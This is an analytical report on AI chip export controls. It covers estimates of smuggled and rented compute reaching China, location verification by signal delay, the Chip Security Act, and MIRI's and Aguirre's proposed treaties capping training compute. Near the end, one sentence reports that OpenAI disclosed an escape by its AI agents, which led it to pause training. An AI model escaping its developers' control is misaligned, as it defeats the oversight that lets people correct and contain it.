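Renting became harder in the second half of 2026. An American agency began mapping these rentals in August, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to them (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*). By early November, Nvidia had set its overseas cloud partners a quota of 51% for non-Chinese customers, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). The BIS rule of 19 November then required licences for the largest arrangements. A ban on renting works faster than a ban on sales because a cloud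 company can cut off a customer at once, whereas smuggled chips stay in China. However, Nvidia won't service smuggled chips.

### Whether the leaks defeat the controls

ChinaTalk's estimate of all the computing power available to China, from the spring of 2026, breaks down as follows:

| Source | Median (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
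| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Imported legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

A colleague at ChinaTalk worked backwards from what Chinese companies do with their chips and also arrived at 2.8 million H100e. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because his total depends heavily on how many chips he assumed were in use. He estimated that chatbots, business software, surveillance, training and other uses needed only about 558,000 H100e. He then multiplied that by five, assuming that just 20% of all the chips China has obtained are working at any moment. Assuming 30% would have given a total of 1.9 million, and assuming 10% would have given 5.6 million.

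About 72% of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, which would be 14.4 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. On ChinaTalk's figures, that is five times what China can use. Without smuggled and rented chips, China would have about 1.4 million H100e and the American lead would be more than tenfold, so smuggling and renting have roughly halved the lead. At the rates in the first case of the waiting-time formula, doubling a follower's computing power shortens its wait by ln 2 ÷ (ln 3 + ln 1.35) years, or about six months, which is a large gain for developers who trail the leaders by months.

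The leaks also matter more than their share of the total suggests, because they supply the best chips. CNAS found that only two of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025, and whose hardware was known, had used Chinese chips for training. The leaks can also provide many chips in one place, which Harithas of CSIS considers more important than national totals. Customers can rent a whole cluster, while smuggled chips often arrive in smaller lots, such as the 200 or 300 at a time that one dealer described. But if someone assembled all 141,000 H100e from the alleged Supermicro scheme, they could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about three weeks.

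Even so, Chinese developers are short of chips, so the controls have not failed completely. Smuggling is expensive. One broker handled a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s. That is $50,000 per chip, including the server, or about twice the usual price of the chip alone. Downing reports that the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's newer B300s had surged to $2.8 million by November 2026. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, by a journalist who toured China's leading AI companies, concludes that shortages of computing power are holding them back. It cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much computing power as the whole Chinese AI industry, though Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI, 1.74 million H100e, matches only the bottom of ChinaTalk's range for China.

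China's total computing power has kept growing. The Institute for Progress estimated it at 4.6 million H100e in October 2026 and forecast 8.8 million for 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). The institute expected the rented part to grow from 1 million to 2.8 million, but it made that forecast before the November rule, which will prevent much of that growth if it works. In the same study, it estimated that the United States has 16 times as much computing power for training as China, a narrower measure than the totals.

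Whether the controls have succeeded depends on their purpose. They have kept China well behind in total computing power, but they have not prevented single training runs of 10^26 FLOP. Huawei's Horinger campus could complete such a run even without smuggled or rented chips.

### Data that would narrow the estimates

A count of rented chips would most improve estimates of how much computing power gets past the controls. The Biden administration proposed in January 2024 to require cloud companies to identify their foreign customers, but no such general requirement exists. The November rule may provide part of the count, because data centres that already rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies now have to apply for licences. If they apply, BIS will learn how much they rent out, but smaller rentals will stay uncounted.

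The share of smuggling that gets detected is unknown, and it can't be worked out from more indictments, but it could be estimated with a random audit. If BIS picked 1,000 exported servers at random and their owners could not produce 50 of them, about 5% of all exported servers would be missing, give or take 1.4 percentage points. Some of those might be lost or broken rather than smuggled, but this estimate would still be far more precise than a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Automatic location checks could provide the same information for every chip that supports them.

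Nvidia could also publish the locations where it found Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips, with enough detail for BIS to confirm them. If the Supermicro case goes to trial, shipping and payment records may show whether $510 million or $2.5 billion worth of servers reached China.

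## Tracking chips after they are sold

Export controls mostly apply when a chip is sold. Afterwards, neither the manufacturer nor BIS usually knows where the chip is, which is one reason estimates of smuggling vary widely. Researchers and lawmakers have proposed ways to check on chips later, from visits by inspectors to functions built into the chip.

### Where a chip is, who uses it and what for

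*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026), a guide from the think tank IAPS, describes three things a government may want to verify. End-location verification establishes that a chip is in a permitted place, end-user verification establishes who owns it or has access to it, and end-use verification establishes that nobody is using it for a prohibited purpose.

A chip can pass one check and fail another. If a Chinese developer rents an H100 in Malaysia, the chip passes a location check because it is where it should be. The BIS rule of November 2026 sets conditions on the country a chip goes to, where the customer is headquartered and what the chip does, so enforcing it requires all three kinds of information.

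To check users, Avellar recommends that exporters search company filings for hidden owners and links to restricted organisations. This works before a sale but can't reveal who gets access later. To find out, Nvidia now wants "neoclouds", companies that buy its chips to rent them out, to hand over customer lists before it allocates any chips, according to a report in The Information cited by Faisal (2026) in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*.

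An exporter can check how chips are used by comparing a customer's stated purpose with its actual business. A property company that orders 10,000 chips for weather forecasting should raise questions, but this comparison would not reveal a real AI company training a prohibited model.

### Registers and inspections

The simplest tool is a register of chips and their owners, like the one Sastry and colleagues discuss. It needs no new technology, but it contains only what owners report, so someone has to check it against the actual chips.

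Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose 10% of the chips at a site are missing. If an inspector picks 30 serial numbers at random from the register and asks to see those chips, the chance that at least one is missing is about 96% (1 − 0.9^30). This works only if the owner doesn't have time to borrow chips from elsewhere or disguise other equipment. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the smugglers deceived auditors.

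Inspections are effective but take a lot of labour, so Avellar would use them mainly for high-risk exports. Having an auditor direct a walk through the data centre by video takes less labour, but the owner could stage the scene or fake the video with AI. The Trump administration asked Congress for $450 million for BIS in the 2027 fiscal year, but Avellar doubts that even this would be enough. Private auditors could do much of the work, but BIS does not yet have a system for accrediting them.

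### Measuring distance by signal delay

A cheaper way to check location is to measure how quickly a chip answers a message. This requires a trusted server at a known location, which engineers call a landmark, and a secret key that the manufacturer stores inside each chip. The check has four steps:

1. The server sends the chip a random number, called a challenge, and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends the result back.
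3. The server stops the timer and checks that the signature belongs to that chip.
4. The server converts the time into a maximum distance.

Because the number is random, nobody can prepare the answer in advance. Because only the chip has the key, another computer can't answer for it. The signal has to travel both ways, so:

**maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2**

Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km per second. If a chip's reply reaches a server 10 milliseconds after the server sent its message, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is at most 1,000 km away. China is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore at its closest, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore this quickly is not in China. Radio signals travel through air faster, at almost 300,000 km per second, so a cautious inspector would use a limit of 1,500 km, which still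 rules out China.

The chip is usually much closer than the maximum, because cables take detours, network equipment adds delays and the chip needs time to sign. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the maximum. The server can reduce the error by repeating the test and keeping the fastest answer. Using several servers also helps, because the chip has to be within the maximum distance of each one.

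An owner can delay a chip's answer to a location test and make the chip seem farther away, but can't make a signal travel faster than light. A fast answer is therefore good evidence that the chip's key is nearby, while a slow one proves little, since the chip could be in China or nearby on a busy network. The test also assumes that the key is still inside the chip. Manufacturers try to make keys hard to extract, but a skilled attacker who has the chip may eventually extract one.

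A chip that is switched off or disconnected doesn't respond, so the method reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. If a smuggler let a chip stop responding, BIS would learn that it was missing but not where it had gone. Investigators would still know which buyer to visit, provided the rules treat a failure to respond as a reason to investigate.

The precision needed depends on where the chip is. Hanoi is about 150 km from China, so a server there would need to receive the chip's reply within 1.5 milliseconds to rule out that the chip had been moved across the border. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That is enough to identify the country in most cases, but not the building.

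Satellite positioning would be more precise outdoors. But GPS signals are too weak to get through data centre walls and are easy to fake, according to *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, an article from the AI news outlet Transformer.

### What prototypes and Nvidia's software have shown

Engineers have demonstrated the delay method on H100s, using ordinary servers in Google's cloud as landmarks. Transformer reports that IAPS estimates the necessary change to the chips' firmware, or built-in software, might cost less than $1 million. A worldwide network would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, for a total of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The upper figure is about the price of 500 H100s.

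Google already tracks the AI chips in its own data centres for security reasons, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. But Google controls both the chips and the buildings, so it doesn't face an owner who wants to deceive it.

Nvidia's tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, dates from 2025. Nvidia officially presented it as a way for large cloud companies to manage their chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software estimates a chip's location from signal delay and from data that servers report about themselves.

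On 30 November 2026, the day before its chief executive testified in Congress, Nvidia said it would make the tool mandatory for neoclouds outside the United States. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that BIS can use the records in its audits and that Nvidia will also keep checking customers' sites after delivery. Nvidia has not given a start date.

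The tool covers more than 100,000 chips so far, about 2% of the 5.9 million that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia is making in 2026 alone. The customers using it agreed to do so before it became mandatory, so tracking has been shown to work with cooperative owners, but the tool's ability to expose uncooperative ones is unproven.

### Licences that lapse and reports on workloads

An expiring licence would stop a missing chip from running, whereas a location check can only reveal that it is missing. The manufacturer or a regulator would give each chip a digital licence for a certain period or amount of computing. A counter inside the chip would track its use, and the chip would slow down or stop when the licence ran out. A smuggled chip would work only until its licence was due for renewal.

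Licences that expire don't require a distance measurement or an internet connection, because the owner could load a new licence by hand. Part of the technology is already in commercial use. Intel, for example, has sold server processors with functions that stay off until the customer buys a digital licence. An expiring licence also needs a counter that the owner can't reset. Owners would have a strong reason to attack this counter, because defeating it would restore the full value of a smuggled chip.

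Workload reports are harder still to produce, because the hardware has to show what a customer computed without exposing the customer's data. Simple measurements give some clues, since a large training run keeps thousands of chips exchanging data for weeks, while chips that answer users' questions usually work in smaller groups. These patterns can't show what a model is learning to do, and a developer could try to disguise them.

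In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard University, proposed a more detailed method. Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model parameters in its memory. The developer would keep records of its training runs, and inspectors could repeat small parts of a run to check that the recorded training produced the fingerprints.

Inspectors could again check a sample. If a hidden training run used 5% of a company's chips and left a fingerprint on each chip it used, a random sample of 100 of the company's chips would have a 99.4% chance of including at least one with a fingerprint. The method is still a proposal, and it would be most useful for a treaty that limited training itself.

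### The Chip Security Act

A bill in Congress would require some of the simpler methods. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, led a matching bill in the House. The original text would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported chips.

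Later versions give the department more time and more choice. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered one in June as an addition to the House defence bill. It would give the department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for data-centre AI chips that anyone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The department could accept any of the following:

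- periodic inspections or stock counts at the approved site
- regular declarations that all chips are accounted for, from American companies that keep secure control of them or from others the department considers reliable
- location checks by signal delay
- another method that gives "significant confidence" that nobody has illegally diverted the chip.

The requirements could differ by region and by company. The department could also keep a register of every exported chip's location and current user, and require companies to report failed checks and signs of tampering.

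The June text does not direct the department to require stronger measures such as a kill switch, which disables a chip remotely, or geofencing, which makes a chip stop working outside a permitted area. It also does not require hardware changes, and it does not apply to gaming cards or to chips inside the United States. The department could waive the requirements if they hurt American companies competing with foreign chips that lack such checks, but it would have to explain its decision to Congress 30 days beforehand.

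If the June timetable became law in December 2026, the main requirements would be due by the end of 2027. The department would then have until the end of 2028 to study improvements and could take up to two more years to impose them.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). By July, Senate negotiators expected to attach it to their own defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the bill gained momentum after the revelations about Huang and the Megaspeed executive, and that it is now in the defence bill awaiting a vote.

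The Act has unusually broad support. FDD Action (2026), a group that favours a hard line on China, says the Act would make the export controls more effective. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, complains that the United States has "no idea" where its most important chips go. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, wants every chip that leaves the country "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to", Faisal reports. Perlo (2026), in *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, reports that companies that track sensitive shipments also support the Act. These companies could gain business from it.

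Some supporters expect tracking to increase exports. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that BIS now has to choose between broad restrictions, which push buyers towards Chinese chips, and generous licences, which help smugglers. It says BIS could safely approve more sales if it could check where chips went. The argument is plausible for sales to third countries, but location checks would not reveal whether a Chinese company was renting them.

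Chipmakers have objected to the cost and questioned whether tracking works. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade groups called the requirements "burdensome" and asked for a feasibility review before any legislation. In March 2026 the association, whose members include Nvidia, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Foster says Nvidia's engineers and other representatives were more confident in private, and that their reaction during technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to questions about it. Still, Nvidia's plan to impose tracking on some of its own customers makes it hard to call tracking infeasible, though it doesn't show that tracking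 would work against determined smugglers.

Others think the Act is too weak. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by someone with no legal background, points out that "periodic" inspections need not be random or unannounced, so owners could prepare for them. The Commerce Department could correct this when it writes the regulations, but the Act leaves so much to its judgement that it could also choose lenient requirements.

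### China's accusation and the risks of tracking

In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged hidden functions in its H20 chip. It cited American lawmakers' calls for chip tracking, as well as claims that Nvidia could locate its chips and shut them down remotely. It published no evidence that the H20 contained such functions.

Nvidia denied the accusation. In a statement quoted by Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025), it wrote that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". It argued that any secret way into a chip would also help hackers.

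A delay check reveals a chip's identity and rough distance, but it can't read the customer's data or turn off the chip, so it is neither a backdoor nor a kill switch. Supporters of the Act make this point in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*. But foreign buyers would have to install software that an American company writes under American law, and they can't easily check everything it does. They already rely on Nvidia's firmware in this way, but a tracking law would give them a reason to worry about what the US government might require next.

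Losing the trust of Chinese buyers would change little for now, since Beijing already presses them to buy domestic chips. The greater commercial risk is that customers in other countries turn to Huawei. Those customers have few alternatives while Huawei lacks enough chips to sell abroad, so American companies would probably lose fewer sales by imposing tracking now than in a few years.

The danger from a security flaw depends on what the tracking system can do. A flaw in a location check might produce a false report or reveal where a sensitive data centre is. If chips need licences that lapse unless renewed, an attacker who interfered with renewals could stop data centres in many countries at once. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that a draft of the Act postponed more invasive measures, such as slowing chips down, until after a feasibility study.

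Privacy risks grow in the same way. A single delay measurement reveals little, but Sastry and colleagues warn that spies would target reports on workloads.

### Chips already sold

The Act's requirements would apply to older chips only when someone moved them to another country or transferred them within a foreign country. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia made about 10 million AI chips in 2025 and 2026. Few of them are in Nvidia's tracking system.

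Some chips that have already been sold could be made trackable later. James Petrie, a security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation shows the necessary key is already inside its processors. A firmware update might then be enough, but the owner would have to install it. Owners of smuggled chips would not, and Nvidia can't penalize them by withdrawing technical support because it already refuses to service those chips.

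New chips will soon outnumber the old ones if sales keep growing as they have. The computing capacity sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months. If this continues, the total stock will double at the same rate, and once every new chip has monitoring:

**unmonitored share = (1/2)^(months since monitoring began ÷ 9)**

If sales instead stayed at their level on the starting date, the share would fall much more slowly, because the existing stock would equal about 13 months of sales. Assuming that no chips wear out, the unmonitored shares would be:

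| Time since monitoring began | Sales keep doubling | Sales stay flat |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 50% | 59% |
| 18 months | 25% | 42% |
| 27 months | 13% | 32% |
| 3 years | 6% | 27% |

These figures assume that monitoring covers every new chip worldwide. The Act would not cover chips in the United States or chips that Huawei makes, so the figures describe, at best, the stock of American chips abroad.

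The amount of unmonitored computing power would also stay large even as its share fell. If the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 grew 2.5-fold a year, the stock would reach about 125 million by the end of 2027, when the Act's requirements might begin. About 35 million of these would be outside the United States if the US share stayed at 72%. That is enough for more than 1,000 simultaneous training runs of 10^26 FLOP, each lasting 90 days. If monitoring began a year earlier, the unmonitored stock abroad would be about 14 million H100e.

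The falling share of compute that is unmonitored matters more for controls on frontier models. For controls on a fixed level of ability, the amount of unmonitored compute that remains matters more, because better methods reduce the compute needed to reach that level. If the requirement falls by two-thirds each year, after three years an unmonitored H100 would contribute as much towards that ability as 27 H100s did when monitoring began.

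## A worldwide limit on chips and research

Governments can use tracking to locate chips, but a worldwide limit also needs rules about what people may do with them. Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that restraint could last only if progress in both hardware and software stopped everywhere. A team at his institute, MIRI, has since drafted a treaty to bring that about. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that countries stop moving towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until somebody can build it safely, which they think could take decades.

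### MIRI's draft agreement

The United States and China would lead the agreement and form its Executive Council, which would act only by consensus. A technical body under the Council would run inspections and adjust the limits, and other countries would join over time. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but few countries recognise it as a state. It could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

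The main limits concern computing power:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Owning more than 16 H100e in one cluster | Only in a declared site open to inspectors |
| Training with up to 10^22 FLOP | Free |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training with more than 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of older models with more than 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

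Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Two of Nvidia's Rubin chips would exceed the limit, and so would about 38 RTX 5090 gaming cards in one building. At half its peak 8-bit speed, an undeclared cluster of 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins, and two years to reach 10^24, where the ban begins.

The ban is strict enough that training DeepSeek-V3 would have broken it. Developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit by mid-2025, and people could keep using those models.

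Each country would have 120 days to find its clusters and bring them into declared sites. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Inspectors would watch them with cameras, measure their power use and repeat some of the computations that owners declared. Owners would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors couldn't verify. The technical body would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

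A member that suspected a hidden site could request a challenge inspection, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the Council would first have to approve the request by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection on their own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled this procedure, lets an inspection go ahead unless three quarters of its council vote against it. Under the draft, the two countries would have to rely on their own intelligence services to detect each other's violations.

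States outside the agreement could not buy AI chips or chipmaking machines from members, though they could rent monitored chips. If a non-member tried to build a superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its facilities. A member could leave after giving 12 months' notice. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the other members could use that time to make sure it didn't keep the means to build a superintelligence.

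### Aguirre's higher caps

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes a looser limit. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that governments should prevent AGI and superintelligence and encourage AI that people can control. The figures are in one of the essay's chapters, Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*:

| | MIRI's draft | Aguirre's plan |
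|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 10^24 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| Reporting starts at | 10^22 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Fastest running system | No fixed limit | 10^20 FLOP per second |
| Limits on research | Broad | No general ban |

Aguirre's speed limit equals the peak 16-bit computing speed of about 100,000 H100 chips and is meant to stop an AI from thinking extremely fast. When he proposed his cap on training compute, no training run had reached it. If the largest runs have kept growing fivefold a year, they now use about five times the cap, so adopting it today would mean shrinking them.

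He expects enforcement to involve only a handful of large companies and to rely on location checks and expiring licences built into the chips. He would also make developers liable for any harm from systems that are at once highly capable, general and autonomous, whether or not the developers were at fault.

Aguirre's way of counting compute would close the gap that distillation opens in the European AI Act. In an appendix, Keep the Future Human counts all the computation that could have affected a model's output, including the training of any other AI that wrote its training text. The total for a small model distilled from a large one would therefore include the large one's total. The rule would be hard to enforce against a developer who had secretly copied a rival's answers, because inspectors would need to know where the training text came from.

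### How better methods undermine a fixed cap

Suppose governments adopt the cap of 10^24 FLOP and methods improve threefold a year. If the cap stays put, permitted models get better. If governments lower it to hold ability constant, they also have to monitor ever smaller clusters:

| Years | Today's equivalent of a 10^24 FLOP run | Cap that holds ability constant | Largest unmonitored cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
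| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 | 16 H100e |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 5.3 H100e |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 0.6 H100e |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 0.07 H100e |

An RTX 5090 gaming card counts as 0.42 H100e, so after about three years and four months governments would have to monitor people who own just one. If the gains were tenfold a year, this would happen after 19 months. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. They therefore want to restrict research too, although they call such restrictions "normally a bad idea". If the restrictions slowed the gains to 1.2-fold a year, the limit would not reach a single gaming card for 20 years.

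A sudden advance would be more dangerous than steady progress because governments would have little warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress at the usual rate.

Aguirre admits that better training methods may force a lower cap or make compute "largely irrelevant", in which case governments would have to regulate models by their risks or abilities. His higher cap also leaves less room for error. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, it would be more than six years before a 10^24 FLOP run could achieve what a 10^27 FLOP run does today.

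### Why research is hard to limit

MIRI's draft would restrict research that greatly improves general-purpose AI or reduces the compute it needs. The restrictions would also cover research on training across scattered chips, better AI chips and better ways of making them. For the most dangerous topics, members would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing the work.

In the United States, such a ban could violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Until 1996 the government classed encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it, and posting it online could count as exporting it. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that his source code was speech and that the licensing system unlawfully restrained it. The court later withdrew the decision to rehear the case,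 but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code.

Despite these cases, courts can still accept limits on speech when the danger is grave enough. But a paper that explains a training method is more clearly speech than a computer program is, and a treaty can't override the Constitution. Withholding public money from such research would be legally easier than banning its publication, though it would do little to stop companies that fund their own research.

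Nuclear physics is the closest precedent for secrecy. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret as soon as anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that its author had pieced together from unclassified material. A judge blocked the article, but the government dropped the case after others published similar information. As Scher and colleagues note, the Supreme Court therefore never ruled on whether the secrecy law is constitutional.

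Nuclear secrets also leaked. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union the design of the American plutonium bomb in 1945. In the 1970s the engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. These leaks did less damage than they might have because a country needed more than knowledge to build a bomb. The Soviet Union didn't test its copy until 1949, partly because it first had to produce the plutonium. A leaked AI training method could be worse, because it reduces the number of chips a country needs.

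AI research also overlaps with ordinary science and engineering. MIRI's draft would allow work on medical diagnosis or drug discovery, but a better way to train a medical model may also improve a general one. The draft might ban Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, a training method that improves reliability, because it also helps combine scattered chips. More efficient chips save electricity but also make a data centre easier to hide.

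Limits on chips would not stop this research by themselves. Sixteen undeclared H100s could train a billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens in about five hours, so they could run some 400 such experiments in 90 days. Governments would therefore also have to monitor researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Inspectors could interview them, track where they work and offer them other jobs, as an international centre did for former Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s. Monitoring everyone with relevant skills would be harder, because about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences and millions more know the basics.

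AI systems that do research would make this kind of supervision much less useful. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem able to bring superintelligence much closer just by running. They warned that once models could, governments would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. By November 2026, Amodei was calling for legal "speed limits" on AI that improves itself (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Sixteen H100s are enough to run a trillion-parameter model. If an open-weight model of that size could find better training methods, it could do so on a cluster that nobody had to declare.

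### Cheating, and the comparison with nuclear safeguards

MIRI's cap is so low that a country could exceed it without a large data centre. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find clusters of around 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect those below 100 to be quite hard to find. A cluster of 1,000 H100s running at half its peak 8-bit speed would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days.

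They deliberately set the cap below the level at which they expect danger, so a single violation would not necessarily be a disaster. The same 1,000 chips would take more than three years to reach 10^26 FLOP. This safety margin shrinks as training methods improve, which is another reason the chip limits depend on the research limits.

Whistleblowers may also reveal what satellites miss, and the draft would protect them and offer them asylum. DeepSeek's paper on V3 lists 199 authors. If each member of a secret team that size had an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is about 86%. For a team of ten, it is only about 10%, so whistleblowing is least likely to expose small research projects.

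A country could also break the agreement openly. Colossus 2, running at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed, could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about two days, leaving other countries almost no time to react. Scher and colleagues say that destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them could extend that time to a decade or more, but they chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI.

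The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) shows that inspectors can supervise a large industry for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities and uses over 1,400 cameras. AI has some of the features that make such supervision possible. A few companies supply the essential machines, chips and memory, and the largest sites are hard to hide.

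However, inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, whereas a chip looks the same after a banned training run as it did before. Inspectors would also have to distinguish forbidden work from the huge amount of ordinary business computing done on AI chips. And the compute needed for a given AI ability keeps falling, unlike the uranium needed for a bomb.

The NPT has also survived failures that an AI agreement might not. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built nuclear weapons anyway, and North Korea joined, left and built them. Scher and colleagues regard a single superintelligence outside the agreement as comparable in danger to a large nuclear war, so by their standard an AI agreement would have to work much better than the NPT.

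### Power, lost benefits and national interests

MIRI's agreement would give two governments vetoes over important AI research and the means to watch the people who do it. Scher and colleagues accept that rulers could abuse these powers, but reply that without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling an aligned superintelligence, which would concentrate power far more. This argument is persuasive only to people who think superintelligence is a realistic prospect, because anyone else would expect the agreement to create the surveillance without preventing anything worse.

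It would also delay the benefits of better general-purpose AI, perhaps for decades. Existing models and specialised systems would remain available, and the technical body could approve exceptions for uses such as medicine. Amodei opposes a halt partly because he expects great benefits from AI, and he believes companies can build it safely. Scher and colleagues answer that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable.

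Which side is right depends on how much risk a delay removes. Suppose better AI could prevent a tenth of the roughly 60 million deaths in the world each year. A one-year delay would then lose 6 million lives. If the halt cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 9%, it would save 80 million lives on average, about as many as 13 years of delay would lose. If it removed the risk entirely, it would save as many as 133 years of delay would lose. The calculation assumes that the halt doesn't fail, and it leaves out future generations. Counting them would strengthen the case for a halt.

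Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody else did, the next competitor would need perhaps two years. Each country therefore has a reason to demand that the agreement cover the other, and other countries too. But Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to agree.

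The limit would also affect the United States and China differently. The United States would lose much of the value of its lead in chips, since it could not use them for larger training runs. China would get inspectors inside American data centres and an end to a race in which it has far less computing power. But the limits on chip research could keep Huawei and SMIC permanently behind, and the United States could veto sales of chipmaking machines to China. China would probably demand changes to those rules, but the changes would make it easier for China to expand quickly if it later left the agreement.

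### What politicians and companies proposed in 2026

On 28 July 2026, AI company employees published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the American government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that senior executives were among the signatories. The letter directly concerns AI research, but the employees asked only for the means to slow development if necessary and proposed no limit on research or chips.

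*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that the letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' escape, which had led the company to pause its model training.

Amodei's November outline goes further on research. He wants Congress to require risk assessments, audits and evaluators inside AI companies, to limit how fast AI can help build its successor, and to pace frontier development as a whole. He suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Anthropic already has a 14-day version of this wait, according to the newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The wait would slow one way of finding better methods without banning any subject of research. On chips, Amodei wants to keep export controls on China while seeking its cooperation on safety, but he considers a general pause infeasible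 and undesirable. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic.

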